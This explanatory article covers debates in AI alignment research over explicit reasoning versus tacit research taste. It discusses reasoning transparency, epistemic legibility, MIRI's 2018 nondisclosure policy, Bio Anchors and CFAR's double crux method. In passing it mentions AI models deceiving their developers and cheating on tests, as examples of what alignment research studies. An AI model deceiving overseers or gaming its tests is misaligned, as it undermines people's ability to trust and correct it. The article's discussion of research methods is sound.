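# Explicit reasoning and hard-to-state judgment in AI alignment research

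## What it means to show your reasoning, and why alignment researchers argue about it

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, especially systems more capable than today's. Some researchers run experiments in which they train a model, test whether it deceives its users, or study its internal workings, while others do work closer to mathematics or philosophy. They all have to choose what to work on long before anyone can tell whether the choice was good, and people in the field disagree about how much of the reasoning behind that choice a researcher should explain to others.

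The disagreement often starts when a researcher tells a colleague that a new agenda (a group of related problems and a plan for attacking them) "feels promising", and the colleague asks for the argument. The colleague wants to know what success would make possible and what result would show that the agenda is a dead end. The researcher tries a couple of answers, doesn't find them convincing either, and falls back on the feeling.

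When a researcher has a feeling about research but can't give an argument for it, one response is that they have more work to do. Without an argument, nobody else can find the mistake, if there is one, and the researcher may not find it either. Many people in alignment therefore hold to an explicit-reasoning norm. They expect a researcher to state the models, evidence and cruxes behind a choice of problem or method. (A crux is a belief that, if it turned out false, would change the person's mind.) Another response is to ask how often the researcher's feelings about research have turned out right, and to act on this one if they often have.

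### Where the norm took hold

The norm developed in a few closely connected places. LessWrong is a discussion site that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, started in 2009. Its members post essays on reasoning and AI and critique them in the comments. The Alignment Forum, a sister site, carries more technical posts and limits who may publish. Much of the debate about alignment happens on these two sites instead of in journals, so posts often serve as papers and the comments as peer review.

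Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that turned to the alignment problem around 2003. By its own account, MIRI worked mainly on establishing communities concerned with existential risk and general problem-solving from about 2006 to 2012, including the "rationality community" around LessWrong.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) taught the habits in person. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in Berkeley in 2012, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*. About 1,900 people attended a program of at least four and a half days (*What's going on at CFAR*, 2025), and some of them later worked at MIRI. The workshops spread "double crux", in which two people who disagree look for one belief that would change both their minds. CFAR (2025) describes the center as active from 2012 to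 2020 and then quiet until mid-2025.

Staff at Open Philanthropy, for years one of the field's largest funders, promoted "reasoning transparency", the practice of writing so that a reader can see what supports each conclusion and how confident the writer is. By June 2022, Open Philanthropy had also given CFAR more than $3.5 million. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and announced its present name, Coefficient Giving, on November 18, 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

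### Tacit knowledge, research taste and theories of impact

People who would trust the researcher's feeling often borrow their vocabulary from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966, reissued 2009), Polanyi started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd but cannot say how. Tacit knowledge is skill or judgment that a person uses reliably but cannot fully put into words. Polanyi thought that science depends on it. Scientists explore by hunches and informed guesses, which may aim at truth before anyone can state them as propositions, according to infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*.

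The word "reliably" matters in that definition because a hunch that is usually wrong isn't tacit knowledge. Reliable and unreliable hunches sound the same to a listener, so someone has to compare them with results to tell them apart.

Research taste is the judgment that guides open-ended decisions in research, such as which problem to take up, which odd result to pursue, and which experiment would settle a question. LessWrong's *Research Taste* defines it as the intuition that leads researchers to productive lines of inquiry. Experienced researchers often use the term more broadly to include their explicit knowledge of the field. Many of them think people learn taste mostly through practice.

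A theory of impact is a stated account of how a piece of research would lead to safer AI. Someone who studies the insides of neural networks might argue that if engineers can read what a model represents, they can catch it planning to deceive them, and that a company that catches a model doing this will not release it. A critic can challenge each step separately. The last step, for instance, is a claim about how companies behave, and progress on neural networks will not make it true. A researcher who says only that a project feels promising gives a colleague no such steps to challenge.

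### Why alignment makes the dispute sharper

In most sciences, a researcher with good but unexplained hunches can earn trust through results. If a chemist keeps choosing productive reactions, colleagues come to rely on her judgment without needing to know her reasons. Alignment researchers have a harder time earning that kind of trust. A flaw in an experiment's design may show up within hours or days, but a bad choice of problem can take months or years to recognize, and a researcher chooses only a limited number of problems in a career.

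Yudkowsky holds an extreme view of how little feedback researchers will get. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that highly capable AI will kill everyone, he argues that humanity has to get alignment right on the "first critical try". Researchers can learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand, but not from a failure that leaves nobody alive. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked.

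That argument depends on some strong premises, chiefly that dangerous systems differ so much from safe ones that lessons from the safe ones transfer poorly. Researchers disagree widely about this. Some expect methods that work on current models to keep working, perhaps with repairs, while others think success on a current model is almost no evidence that they will. But feedback is scarce even if Yudkowsky is wrong, because researchers who expect many survivable, instructive failures still have to choose problems now for systems that nobody has built.

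The shortage is also worse for some kinds of work than for others. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they watch a metric, such as how often a model cheats on its tests. In what he calls normal science, they run experiments, argue over the interpretation, and make predictions that further experiments can check. Carlsmith thinks that a lot of alignment research is normal science, and that people have a good record of judging it. The worrying category is conceptual research, which includes early proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, overall safety strategies, and attempts to say what an agent is. People evaluate this work by thinking and arguing until they reach a view, and they get no answer afterwards to check that view against.

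The categories shift over time. Carlsmith points out that ideas about deceptive AI began as theory and became testable as models improved. Still, he reports that some people think conceptual work is basically the only alignment research that matters, while others think it basically irrelevant. A split that wide would probably not last in a field with quick feedback. It also means that the field has no agreed method the colleague could appeal to. In a settled science, the researcher might answer, "this is how we attack such problems", and the colleague would probably let it go.

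In *Limits to Legibility* (2022), the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit compares someone new to AI safety, trying to judge between Yudkowsky and the researcher Paul Christiano, to a Go novice watching two grandmasters disagree about a board. The novice can't even have them play it out, because in a sense both are on the same side. One reader objected in the comments that the comparison flatters alignment researchers, because grandmasters have played and won a great many games, which trained their intuition and lets outsiders check their claim to expertise. The reply was that alignment researchers have records too, since anyone can look up who first made which good argument. That is true, but readers must still judge whether an old argument was good, which they don't have to do to tell who won a game of Go.

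### Four things people call illegible

People on these forums often call a claim or a line of work "illegible" when they can't see the reasoning behind it. They use the word for at least four situations, any of which might explain why the colleague never got an argument.

The researcher may have good reasons but have explained them badly. Elizabeth Van Nostrand's *Epistemic Legibility* (2022) is about how easily a reader can check a claim, whether or not the claim is true. She gives a made-up figure for English GDP in 1700, with a named method and a reference to the tax records. The figure is almost certainly wrong, but it is very legible because a critic could say exactly where the error is. "Historically, England was rich" gives a critic nothing specific to check. Authors can fix this kind of illegibility by writing a better draft.

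A researcher can have a sound judgment but be unable to put it into words, and a better draft won't solve this problem of tacit knowledge. Michael Faraday, for example, discovered a wide range of electromagnetic effects by following an intuition that he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes, which James Clerk Maxwell later turned into a few equations. An interviewer might draw out some of this knowledge, or a student might absorb it by working alongside the expert. Kulveit thinks that simply pressing harder for reasons can backfire, because people then give arguments that had little to do with how they reached the conclusion.

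Wei Dai, a longtime writer on these forums, applies the word to problems. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), a safety problem is illegible when company leaders and policymakers cannot see it or cannot understand it, and so may release an AI system before the problem is solved. A problem can be illegible to them even if a specialist described it clearly years ago. An explanation that reaches the people who make the decision would help more than another careful paper for specialists, which might not change anything.

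A researcher may also be able to give the argument but decide not to. The best-known example in alignment is a policy MIRI adopted in 2018.

### MIRI's decision not to publish

In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Nate Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* that results would stay inside the institute unless the staff decided to release a particular one, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. The rule covered a program MIRI had begun the year before. Its researchers were looking for new foundations for AI that people could understand and direct, as an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections used to train neural networks. Soares called the aim "deconfusion", by which he meant being able to think about a topic without constantly and accidentally talking nonsense.

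One reason for the policy was the risk that an insight that helps people align AI might also help them build more powerful AI. Soares thought it very hard to know in advance which insights would. His example of a safe one was interval arithmetic, a way of computing with upper and lower bounds. It keeps track of rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster, so its inventor could publish it without worry. His other example was probability theory, which cannot recognize a cat in a photograph but was central to how people discovered the machine learning that can. MIRI did not know whether its own results would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory.

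Soares also described how some researchers held back from thinking of ideas that might turn out to be dangerous. At closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing they said would be shared outside, they reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. This evidence is self-reported, and nobody compared the quality of the ideas from open and closed meetings.

The reason most relevant to the explicit-reasoning norm was speed. MIRI expected to find the important insights sooner if its researchers did not feel "pressure to justify our intuitions to wide audiences". The Faraday example comes from the same post, in which Soares compared MIRI's work at the time to Faraday's journal, which most scientists could safely ignore until Maxwell had distilled it. So the policy was only partly about secrecy. MIRI also held back reasoning that its researchers could not yet have stated well.

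Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, get less outside criticism, do less to speed up other people's work, give donors less to judge, and have the trouble of keeping secrets. He said he wanted only to convey his thinking, and declined to argue that any rational person in his position would choose the same policy. He explained the policy clearly and at length but disclosed very little about the research.

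At the time, Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research to end soon. Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, he reported that it had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He could not say whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Outsiders could not help with that diagnosis because they had not seen the work, which I think is a real drawback of the policy.

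Publication would not necessarily have saved the program. Researchers abandon public agendas too, and according to Soares, few people had made much use of MIRI's earlier published theory.

The concern about donors turned out to be less serious than the others. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, the funder that had promoted reasoning transparency, gave MIRI $4.38 million. MIRI also kept most of its other research private by default, and warned that its published work was unrepresentative of the whole. Outsiders could see the private research only if MIRI chose to publish it or, as Soares had suggested, to share particular findings with groups it trusted. Writing lessons and skilled interviewers would not have given them access.

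### What the two sides disagree about

The two main positions are closer than forum arguments can make them sound. People who favor the norm want researchers to write so that others can check their work, to say what would change their minds, and to be less confident in judgments they cannot defend. People who resist a strong norm think the best judgment in the field is partly tacit, and that researchers should be free to act on it before they can produce an argument. Kulveit, who belongs to the second camp, still thinks society as a whole would gain from somewhat more transparent reasoning, but he doubts the value of pushing it much further among people who already prize it.

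Much of the disagreement is about questions of fact, some of which psychologists have studied outside AI. Does having to justify a judgment make it better or worse? Can an interviewer get an expert to explain knowledge the expert has never put into words, or do newcomers have to learn it by working alongside the expert? When a researcher's salary or reputation depends on the answer, does stating reasons expose the bias or help hide it? And does the demand for arguments lead researchers to choose problems that are easy to argue for over problems that matter more?

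## The case for writing so that others can check

Elizabeth Van Nostrand arrived at the idea of epistemic legibility by checking books. In a series of "epistemic spot checks" on her blog, she took claims from a nonfiction book and looked up whether the evidence supported them. She wanted to rule out the obviously bad books before she spent much time on them, not to verify whole books. The habit changed what she meant by an easy read, from a book she could understand with little effort to one in which she could quickly see which claims the conclusion depended on and how to check them.

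*Epistemic Legibility* argues that being easy to argue with is a virtue separate from being correct. Of its example claims, an invented GDP figure for 1700 is the easiest to argue with and "Historically, England was rich" is the hardest. "Historically, England was richer than France" falls between them. A critic can look up that comparison, but without a date or a measure of wealth it is hard to know what would count against it.

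Much of Van Nostrand's argument is about the work left to critics. A critic can dispute a single stated reason for a conclusion, but if someone gives no reason, the critic has to imagine every possible one, answer them all, and still worry about having missed one. Many critics will give up instead, and Van Nostrand admits that she is much more likely to do so in such cases. She calls the result a tax on legibility, because clear writers draw criticism that vague writers escape.

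She advises writers to replace "probably" and "a lot" with numbers, even very rough ones, and to cite the page instead of the whole book. They should define any term that an outsider might misread, and spell out the steps from the evidence to the conclusion. They should also make clear whether an example is evidence or only an illustration. It is evidence if the writer would change their mind on learning that it was false. She accepts gut feeling and "someone I really trust told me so" as grounds for a belief, provided the writer labels them.

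Readers can mistake a clear style for a checkable argument, as Van Nostrand did. When she first read *Against the Grain*, James C. Scott's book about the earliest states, she expected it to be the easiest spot check she had ever done. When she later tried to check a date for the first walled state, she found that Scott had not defined "state" in the preface, the introduction or the first three chapters.

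She also argues that how legible a writer's reasoning should be depends on what the writer wants from other people. Someone with a half-formed idea can fairly ask others not to attack it yet, but that limits what they can ask others to do about it. By that standard, an alignment researcher can spend a month of their own time on an agenda because it feels promising, but they should give a funder an argument for it when asking for three years' salary.

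### What reasoning transparency asks for

Luke Muehlhauser published *Reasoning Transparency* in December 2017, while he worked at Open Philanthropy. He starts from the premise that readers of any analysis want to know how much it should change their view. He asks writers to open with a summary whose points link to the fuller arguments, and to say which considerations matter most to the conclusion. He also wants them to say how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it.

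A reader can't tell from a citation whether the author studied the source or skimmed it, or whether the author's belief depends on it. Van Nostrand, for example, says that when she wanted to mention something she already believed, she used to search for it and link to the first article that supported it. If someone had discredited the article, she would not necessarily have changed her mind.

Muehlhauser lists kinds of support an author might have for a claim, from careful study of papers the author is qualified to assess, to a quick skim of papers the author can barely judge, to a source the author has forgotten but remembers trusting. His own reports include remarks about how much he checked. In one about insomnia, he wrote that wrist-worn motion sensors "supposedly (I haven't checked)" agree well with laboratory recordings of sleep. In another review, he said he had spent less than an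 hour on it.

One example is Muehlhauser's 2017 report on consciousness, which estimated how likely various species were to be conscious and included a table comparing the animals on four factors. Muehlhauser explained that he produced the probabilities by intuition, then asked himself what seemed to be affecting them, and filled in the table afterwards. Without that explanation, readers would naturally assume he had combined the factors to get the probabilities. The explanation partly answers Kulveit's worry about reasons made up on demand, because readers at least know that the table isn't the source of the estimates.

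Muehlhauser, one of the norm's main advocates, also thinks that when authors can't provide much of the reasoning behind a judgment, it is most transparent "to simply say so". His version of the norm is therefore less demanding than its critics sometimes fear. A researcher who writes "this is a general intuition and I can't break it down" has complied with it. This keeps readers from mistaking the intuition for a finding, although they still can't check it.

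### The worldview investigations

Open Philanthropy had been moving away from full disclosure when Muehlhauser wrote. A year earlier, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, had explained why in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (2016). He described a rapidly growing gap between the reasons the staff had for their beliefs and the reasons they could share efficiently. He had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about the risks of advanced AI, and they still gave only a broad outline. Open Philanthropy stopped writing in detail about every grant.

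Around the start of 2019, Open Philanthropy began an ambitious effort in the other direction by setting up a team for "worldview investigations" to research and document the main beliefs behind its priorities, especially those about AI. Joe Carlsmith joined that year and later led the team. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he recalls the team's hypotheses being summarized as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The team's reports covered when transformative AI might arrive, how quickly it might then improve, whether it could cause explosive economic growth, and whether it might seek power over people.

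At an early meeting, Carlsmith's team decided to write for a thoughtful person who did not trust Open Philanthropy's staff or advisers. That person should be able to understand the organization's view of AI, and then either accept it or tell the staff where they were going wrong. The model was GiveWell's research on charities that distribute mosquito nets. GiveWell's review of one of them, the Against Malaria Foundation, had 125 endnotes, archived copies of most sources and a list of open questions. Muehlhauser thought meeting that standard was probably too much work for most analysts. Carlsmith's team tried to approach it on questions that no field trial could settle.

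Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", usually called Bio Anchors, is an example of reasoning laid out so that others could check it. Cotra estimated when AI would become powerful enough to transform the world. GPT-3, the most advanced model at the time, had taken about 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. She estimated how many operations training a transformative system would take, using comparisons with biology such as the computation the human brain performs. She also estimated how quickly developers were gaining access to more computing power, and how quickly better methods were reducing the amount they needed. Together these estimates gave a range of dates, and a reader who thought the dates were wrong could look for the faulty estimate.

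According to Carlsmith, the team knew that most of its potential audience would not engage with the reports in this way. It bet that making this possible would be good for Open Philanthropy's thinking and other people's.

### Who finds the mistakes

One argument for checkable writing is that people find errors sooner. Van Nostrand gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. By her account, the US Centers for Disease Control and the World Health Organization held that the virus could not be airborne because its particles were larger than five microns, but never said where that threshold came from. A researcher later spent dozens to hundreds of hours tracing the threshold, which probably came from studies of tuberculosis, a disease that has to get deeper into the lungs than most. If the agencies had cited a source, critics could have found the problem much earlier.

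She contrasts this with *Mindset*, in which the psychologist Carol Dweck reports that children behave differently after praise for effort than after praise for intelligence. Van Nostrand thinks the book is very wrong. But because Dweck printed the exact words the experimenters used, the blogger Scott Alexander could point out that the whole intervention consisted of a few words in one sentence, and Van Nostrand could object that the experimenters had lied to the children about their scores.

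In *Minimal-trust investigations* (2021), Karnofsky describes finding a more serious error while investigating whether mosquito nets work. Some people had told GiveWell that malaria fell wherever charities handed out nets. In at least one case, the figures behind this claim were estimates based on the assumption that malaria would be lower where there were more nets, yet people were citing them as evidence that nets reduce malaria. GiveWell caught the circularity because it could find out how the figures had been produced. The rest of the case for nets held up fairly well.

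These are individual cases, chosen by people who already favored checking. Better evidence comes from GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, which published their reasoning for years, but it supports only part of the claim. In 2007 Karnofsky called large foundations' secrecy about their reasoning "the most unbelievably mind-blowing arrogance of all time". He believed then that useful knowledge was so widely spread that the best way to find the truth was to publish everything and invite anyone to comment. But in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*, Karnofsky (2017) was hard-pressed to think of cases where a public comment from an unexpected source had raised an important new point and changed the staff's views. The valuable criticism came from a small number of well-informed people, most of whom had some relationship with the staff.

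Karnofsky concedes that he and his colleagues may have failed to learn from outsiders who were right, and that he valued public discussion more when he was an outsider himself. His account is still discouraging, because he had expected strangers to help and had worked for years to make that possible.

He is much more positive about writing as a way for authors to find their own errors. In *Holden Karnofsky on Transparent Research Analyses*, an interview by Muehlhauser (2013) for MIRI, he said that GiveWell used to wait until its research felt finished before writing it up. The staff then kept rethinking conclusions and reopening investigations, because trying to make the case reminded them of issues that had slipped to the back of their minds. They switched to writing during the research. A reader of Van Nostrand's post similarly found that having to explain each belief in private notes exposed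 weak areas the reader hadn't known about.

### Readers who cannot check everything

Another argument is that when researchers show their reasoning, readers don't have to defer to whoever has the most status. Readers can't check everything themselves, though. Karnofsky estimates that 99% of what he believes rests on some form of trust. He picks a small part of a subject, investigates it as deeply as he can, and looks for people who reason well about that part. He then trusts those people more on the rest of the subject.

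Readers can use checkable writing in the same way. Karnofsky thought very few of GiveWell's supporters had read everything, but they could gain confidence by spot-checking a few claims. A newcomer to alignment who can't judge between Yudkowsky and Christiano overall might still be able to follow one narrow argument between them and see who answers the objections. Karnofsky warns that the newcomer may misunderstand the part they chose, and that a real expert may not have studied it. He has found the method useful but reports no test of whether it leads people to trust the right experts.

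The benefit to newcomers is easier to believe because the claim is more modest. Karnofsky told Muehlhauser that new employees could absorb GiveWell's old material more easily once it was written for a general audience. When he later questioned the value of public discussion, several readers replied that he had overlooked its value to them. One said that Open Philanthropy's published research had saved months of duplicated work, and that without it their own conclusions would often have been worse. Another said they started with that research whenever they looked into a new area. These readers were enthusiastic, so their comments are weak evidence about the average reader, but they had clearly learned something. Karnofsky also wondered how the next generation of informed critics would develop if all the serious conversations happened in private.

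### Conclusions that suit the author

Advocates of the norm also hope it makes self-serving conclusions harder to defend. Suppose a researcher at an AI company concludes that her employer's approach to safety is the best one. A skeptic who sees only her conclusion can do little except question her motives, but if she sets out her reasoning, the skeptic can look for a step that seems too generous to her employer.

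This is plausible, but the writing on legibility and reasoning transparency offers little evidence for it beyond examples of candor. Muehlhauser wrote in his consciousness report that he had accepted its four main assumptions before he began and ended up more convinced of them. He said this might be because the arguments were good, or because he was about as prone to confirmation bias as nearly everyone else. Readers can discount his conclusions accordingly, but an author who wanted to mislead, or who had not noticed the bias, would have left that information out.

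### The cost in research time

Writing so that others can check takes time that could go to research. Karnofsky estimated that it took "maybe half" of the time GiveWell spent on research, and said that in some sense the staff could learn twice as much if they didn't have to share what they learned. MIRI decided not to publish partly for a similar reason, because it hoped to make faster progress.

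Karnofsky would have wanted to spend almost as much time on clear, supported write-ups even if no outsider could ever read them, because the staff thought better when they wrote. This reason applies only when the people doing the research also do the writing. Open Philanthropy's program officers originally wrote one document as both an internal recommendation and a public explanation. By 2016 other staff were writing the public versions. This saved the officers some time, but the public write-ups became harder to justify because they no longer helped the organization document its own thinking.

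Muehlhauser's answer is to do the parts that take little time. Adding "I haven't checked" takes a few seconds, while archiving every source takes much longer. In the comments on the EA Forum copy of *Reasoning Transparency*, one reader argued that the practice suits analytic questions better than broad ones such as what gives life meaning. Another made a good case for labeling one's evidence even on broad questions, asking whether it would really be less useful there to know if the author was drawing on their own prize-winning research, a survey of a hundred people or personal experience. A third commenter agreed, but added that the practice can reduce exploration and makes writing more laborious. Nobody gave figures on how much research the extra writing displaces.

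### When a clear argument is wrong

A checkable argument can also persuade people of something false. Van Nostrand accepts this and describes advertisements for alternative medicine that only imitate legibility. They open with precise, well-referenced numbers about neurons and neurotransmitters, then introduce a pill without explaining how it affects either. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post made the same complaint about think tanks and governments, which can fill a bogus argument with citations because they expect nobody to check them.

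Readers may not notice whether a claim is supported. One commenter on Van Nostrand's post quoted the blogger Dynomight, who had written that some humidifiers might be harmful and cited dozens of papers. People kept complaining that the humidifier article had no citations until Dynomight rewrote it in a gentler tone, with more concessions at the start.

The usual argument for writing out one's reasoning is that it makes mistakes easy to find. Bio Anchors is a good test of that, because Cotra laid out her assumptions with unusual care. Her central estimates put transformative AI around the 2050s. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that its premises were impressively accurate but its conclusion was about twenty years too late, judging by what forecasters now expect. Because Cotra published separate estimates instead of only a hunch about the 2050s, readers can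 ask which one failed. A leading candidate is her estimate of how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation that training requires.

But the assumptions had been public since 2020, and critics still did not reliably find the weak one. Alexander finds that when Cotra's contemporaries challenged an assumption, it usually turned out to be right. Correcting the faulty number might not have fixed the forecast at the time, either. If a faster rate of progress had produced a date that seemed absurdly early in 2020, a forecaster could easily have found reasons to change another estimate.

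## Stating cruxes in public

A critic who can see a whole argument, as Cotra's critics could, doesn't necessarily know which part would change the author's mind if it turned out to be wrong. CFAR developed double crux so that two people who disagree can tell each other what would change their minds.

### How double crux works

Duncan Sabien, then a CFAR instructor, described the method in a write-up that CFAR published in November 2016. Sabien writes that in an ordinary argument, people guess what the other side's view depends on and attack that, while making their own view hard to attack. Someone can easily spend ten minutes proving a point that was never going to change the listener's mind. But people know the structure of their own beliefs much better than their opponents do, so they could save a lot of time by describing it.

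Suppose one person thinks middle school students should wear uniforms and another thinks they shouldn't. They first define their disagreement in clear terms, with a specific case if they can find one. Each then lists, alone, the beliefs that would change their own mind if they proved false. When they compare lists, they look for a belief that they disagree about and that would change either person's mind. That belief might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes.

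Before going further, they each imagine learning the answer and ask whether it would change their mind, because the crux a person states may not be the real one. If the crux is too vague to check, they treat it as a new disagreement and look for a crux beneath it, repeating this until they reach something they can look up or test.

In the CFAR handbook's version of *Double Crux*, Sabien counts it as a success when both people accept the same if-then statements, even if they never settle the crux. For example, they might agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying, and shouldn't otherwise. Their disagreement then depends on whether uniforms prevent bullying, which researchers can study.

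To use the method, both people have to take seriously that they might be wrong and assume that the other person reached their view for reasons. They have to believe that the question has an answer, even if nobody can find it in practice, and be curious what it is. They also need to feel safe enough with each other to point out where their own view is weakest.

Dan, another member of CFAR's staff, expected double crux to be most useful when people are about to act on the answer, each is one of the other's best available sources of information, and neither began with a detailed model of their own reasoning. One of his examples is two co-founders who disagree about whether their startup should put most of its effort into improving its product. Two alignment researchers choosing an agenda are in a similar position, since they can't look up the answer either.

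The method can waste time when better sources exist. One reader of the handbook described trying it with several practitioners on a question the reader compared to whether a surgeon is cutting correctly. None of them knew the subject, but they kept searching for testable beliefs among the things they already knew instead of opening a textbook.

### One strong reason or ten weak ones

Whether double crux works also depends on how a person's reasons support their conclusion. Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, disagree about an interpretability agenda, a plan for studying the internal workings of AI models. Each would spend a year on it if they thought it had at least a 25% chance of being useful.

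In one version of the disagreement, everything depends on whether the structures that the agenda's tools find in small models also exist in the largest ones. Ana and Ben agree that the agenda is 60% likely to be useful if they do and 10% likely if they don't. But Ana is 90% sure that they do, and Ben thinks the chance is only 10%. Their overall estimates are:

- Ana: 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%
- Ben: 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%

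So Ana would join the project and Ben wouldn't. They compare their lists of cruxes and find the same belief on both. They can test it by running the tools on a large model, and the answer will leave them both at 60% or both at 10% on the agenda. That one experiment would close a 40-percentage-point gap and change what one of them does next year. Even an unclear result that left them both at 50% on the crux would bring them both to 35% on the agenda.

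Now suppose no single belief matters that much. Ana and Ben both start at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and know of ten independent considerations in the agenda's favor, such as a neat result on a toy problem, a strong team, and the success of a similar method in another field. Ana thinks each one multiplies the odds by 1.3. Together they multiply the odds by 1.3^10, or about 13.8, which takes her to roughly 60%. Ben agrees that all ten favor the agenda but thinks each multiplies the odds by only 1.05, which takes him to about 15%.

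They disagree about as much as before, but now they have nothing good to test. If Ben completely refutes one of the ten considerations, Ana goes from 60% to 54%. He would have to refute six before she fell below 25% and gave up on the agenda. If Ana answers honestly, she can't name any single belief that would flip her view, and the method stalls. If she names her favorite consideration because the exercise calls for a crux, they spend the afternoon on a consideration that could move her by only six percentage points.

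### Lewis's objection

Gregory Lewis, who had worked in public health and posted as Thrasymachus, argued in "Contra double crux" (2017) that informed disagreements usually rest on many weak considerations, like the ten in Ana and Ben's case. His own views on whether God exists, whether Britain should raise its top rate of tax, and whether MIRI was doing good work each drew on many considerations, and he often wouldn't switch sides if he lost the most important one. He thought that very capable people disagree about how much a piece of evidence should count, but seldom about whether it is relevant or which way it points.

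Even when both people have cruxes, the cruxes may differ. Lewis and Carl Shulman, who later took part in MIRI's published debates, bet on whether MIRI's research was good. Lewis expected to change his mind substantially if he lost. Shulman could lose and still think well of MIRI because of other evidence.

Lewis also proposed a way to check whether a claimed crux is real. If someone would not believe a conclusion without a certain belief, they can't consistently be more confident in the conclusion than in that belief. He imagined someone who is 90% sure that raising taxes is bad, and whose supposed crux is that it would cause a recession, which they think is 60% likely. Even if a recession would make the tax rise certainly bad, this person would still have to be at least 75% sure it was bad without one, so the recession is a strong consideration for them but not a crux. Lewis offered odds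 of 5 to 1 that if CFAR asked its skilled users for both numbers, more than a quarter of their answers would break the rule. CFAR's staff replied that they couldn't collect that data at the time.

His most serious worry was that double crux might make people's beliefs less accurate. If people with good judgment usually base their confidence on many considerations, someone who finds that a controversial belief depends on a single consideration has probably given that consideration too much weight. Two people who both make this mistake can settle their shared crux, agree, and end up further from the truth.

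Lewis preferred a method he had seen very good philosophers use, in which each person offers the considerations that seem strongest to them. They rank these by how much each one affects their confidence and how likely anyone is to change their mind about it, then discuss them in that order. They move on when a topic stops being productive, sometimes because one person would learn more by reading a book. Ana and Ben would still need a long time to get through ten considerations this way, but Ana wouldn't have to pretend that a single consideration was decisive.

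### The replies, and the evidence for them

Sabien accepted that careful thinkers often have many reasons for a belief. In Sabien's view, though, most people usually have one reason that far outweighs the rest, and they collect the others afterwards because twenty reasons sound better than one.

Eli Tyre, who was doing much of the work on improving the method, pointed out that many separate reasons can share an assumption that nobody has noticed. I can cite textbooks and school experiments for my belief that falling objects accelerate at 9.8 meters per second squared, but all of that evidence becomes irrelevant if I learn that I am standing on the Moon. Ana's ten considerations might all come from work on small models. If she then learns that nothing from small models carries over to large ones, she goes straight back to 10%. The arithmetic above treated the considerations as independent,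 and people can easily believe their own reasons are independent when they aren't.

This reply is the best one because it shows how someone could have a crux and fail to find it. It helps only when the two people disagree about an assumption they thought they shared. In a real example from Tyre, one person was astonished to learn that the other expected open borders to barely change immigration. They settled the question with published statistics and a rough estimate.

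CFAR's write-up had already partly allowed for beliefs that rest on many reasons. It said that if each person has something like eight partial cruxes, any five of which would be enough to change their mind, they should say so and continue in whatever way seems best. Lewis thought that this relaxed version of the method was ordinary good discussion with extra jargon. Sabien answered that people often become more collaborative when an instructor tells them to look for cruxes, but not when the instructor tells them to be collaborative.

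CFAR's evidence that the method works was informal. Sabien said that CFAR had taught it to several hundred people at workshops, and that more of them found it useful than not. The staff also had survey answers from 124 participants, who had paired up, picked a disagreement and tried the method for about twenty minutes. Of these, 49% said they had found a double crux. Participants rated the value of the conversation at 7.8 out of 10 on average, with an average of 8.1 among those who had found a double crux and 7.6 among those who hadn't.

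The 49% figure is some evidence against Lewis's claim that double cruxes are rare. But the participants chose their own topics and judged for themselves whether they had found a double crux, which the class had just taught them to do. The ratings suggest that they enjoyed the conversations almost as much when they didn't find one.

CFAR also ran a rough comparison at one workshop. Instructors taught double crux to half the group, while Sabien taught the other half how conversations go wrong and what a good one needs. The double crux half did noticeably better when they later tried to resolve disagreements. But the other half hadn't learned to turn a disagreement into specific predictions, and Sabien recognized that this could explain the result.

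Tyre was cautious about double crux, even though he was developing it. He had seen it completely resolve disagreements, but mostly between CFAR staff who knew it very well. He thought most of its value came from habits people could use in any conversation, such as asking what would change their own mind, and he wasn't convinced that double crux was the best framework available.

Lewis compared the testimonials to those of alternative medicine, which also has many satisfied customers. People who have paid a lot for a workshop and enjoyed the company have reasons to think it helped them, and the staff have reasons to agree. Sabien acknowledges in the handbook that the method "has yet to receive formal study". CFAR had reasonable evidence that many people liked double crux, but very little on whether they held more accurate beliefs afterwards.

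### The 2021 conversations

Alignment researchers have also argued about their disagreements at length in public. In 2021 MIRI set up several chat channels in which Yudkowsky debated the alignment researcher Richard Ngo, with Nate Soares moderating. Christiano, Cotra, Karnofsky, Shulman and others joined later. MIRI published the transcripts almost unedited, so readers could see the false starts as well as the arguments.

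Much of the debate with Ngo was about "consequentialism", roughly, choosing actions for the outcomes they lead to. Yudkowsky thought it explained a lot about why very capable AI would be hard to control. According to MIRI's summary, Ngo doubted that it was much use for predicting how such systems would behave. Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, an outside reader's notes, describes Ngo as finding such abstractions at least messier to apply to the real world than Yudkowsky did. This kind of crux is awkward because two people can agree that their disagreement depends on how far to trust an abstract argument and still have no experiment to run.

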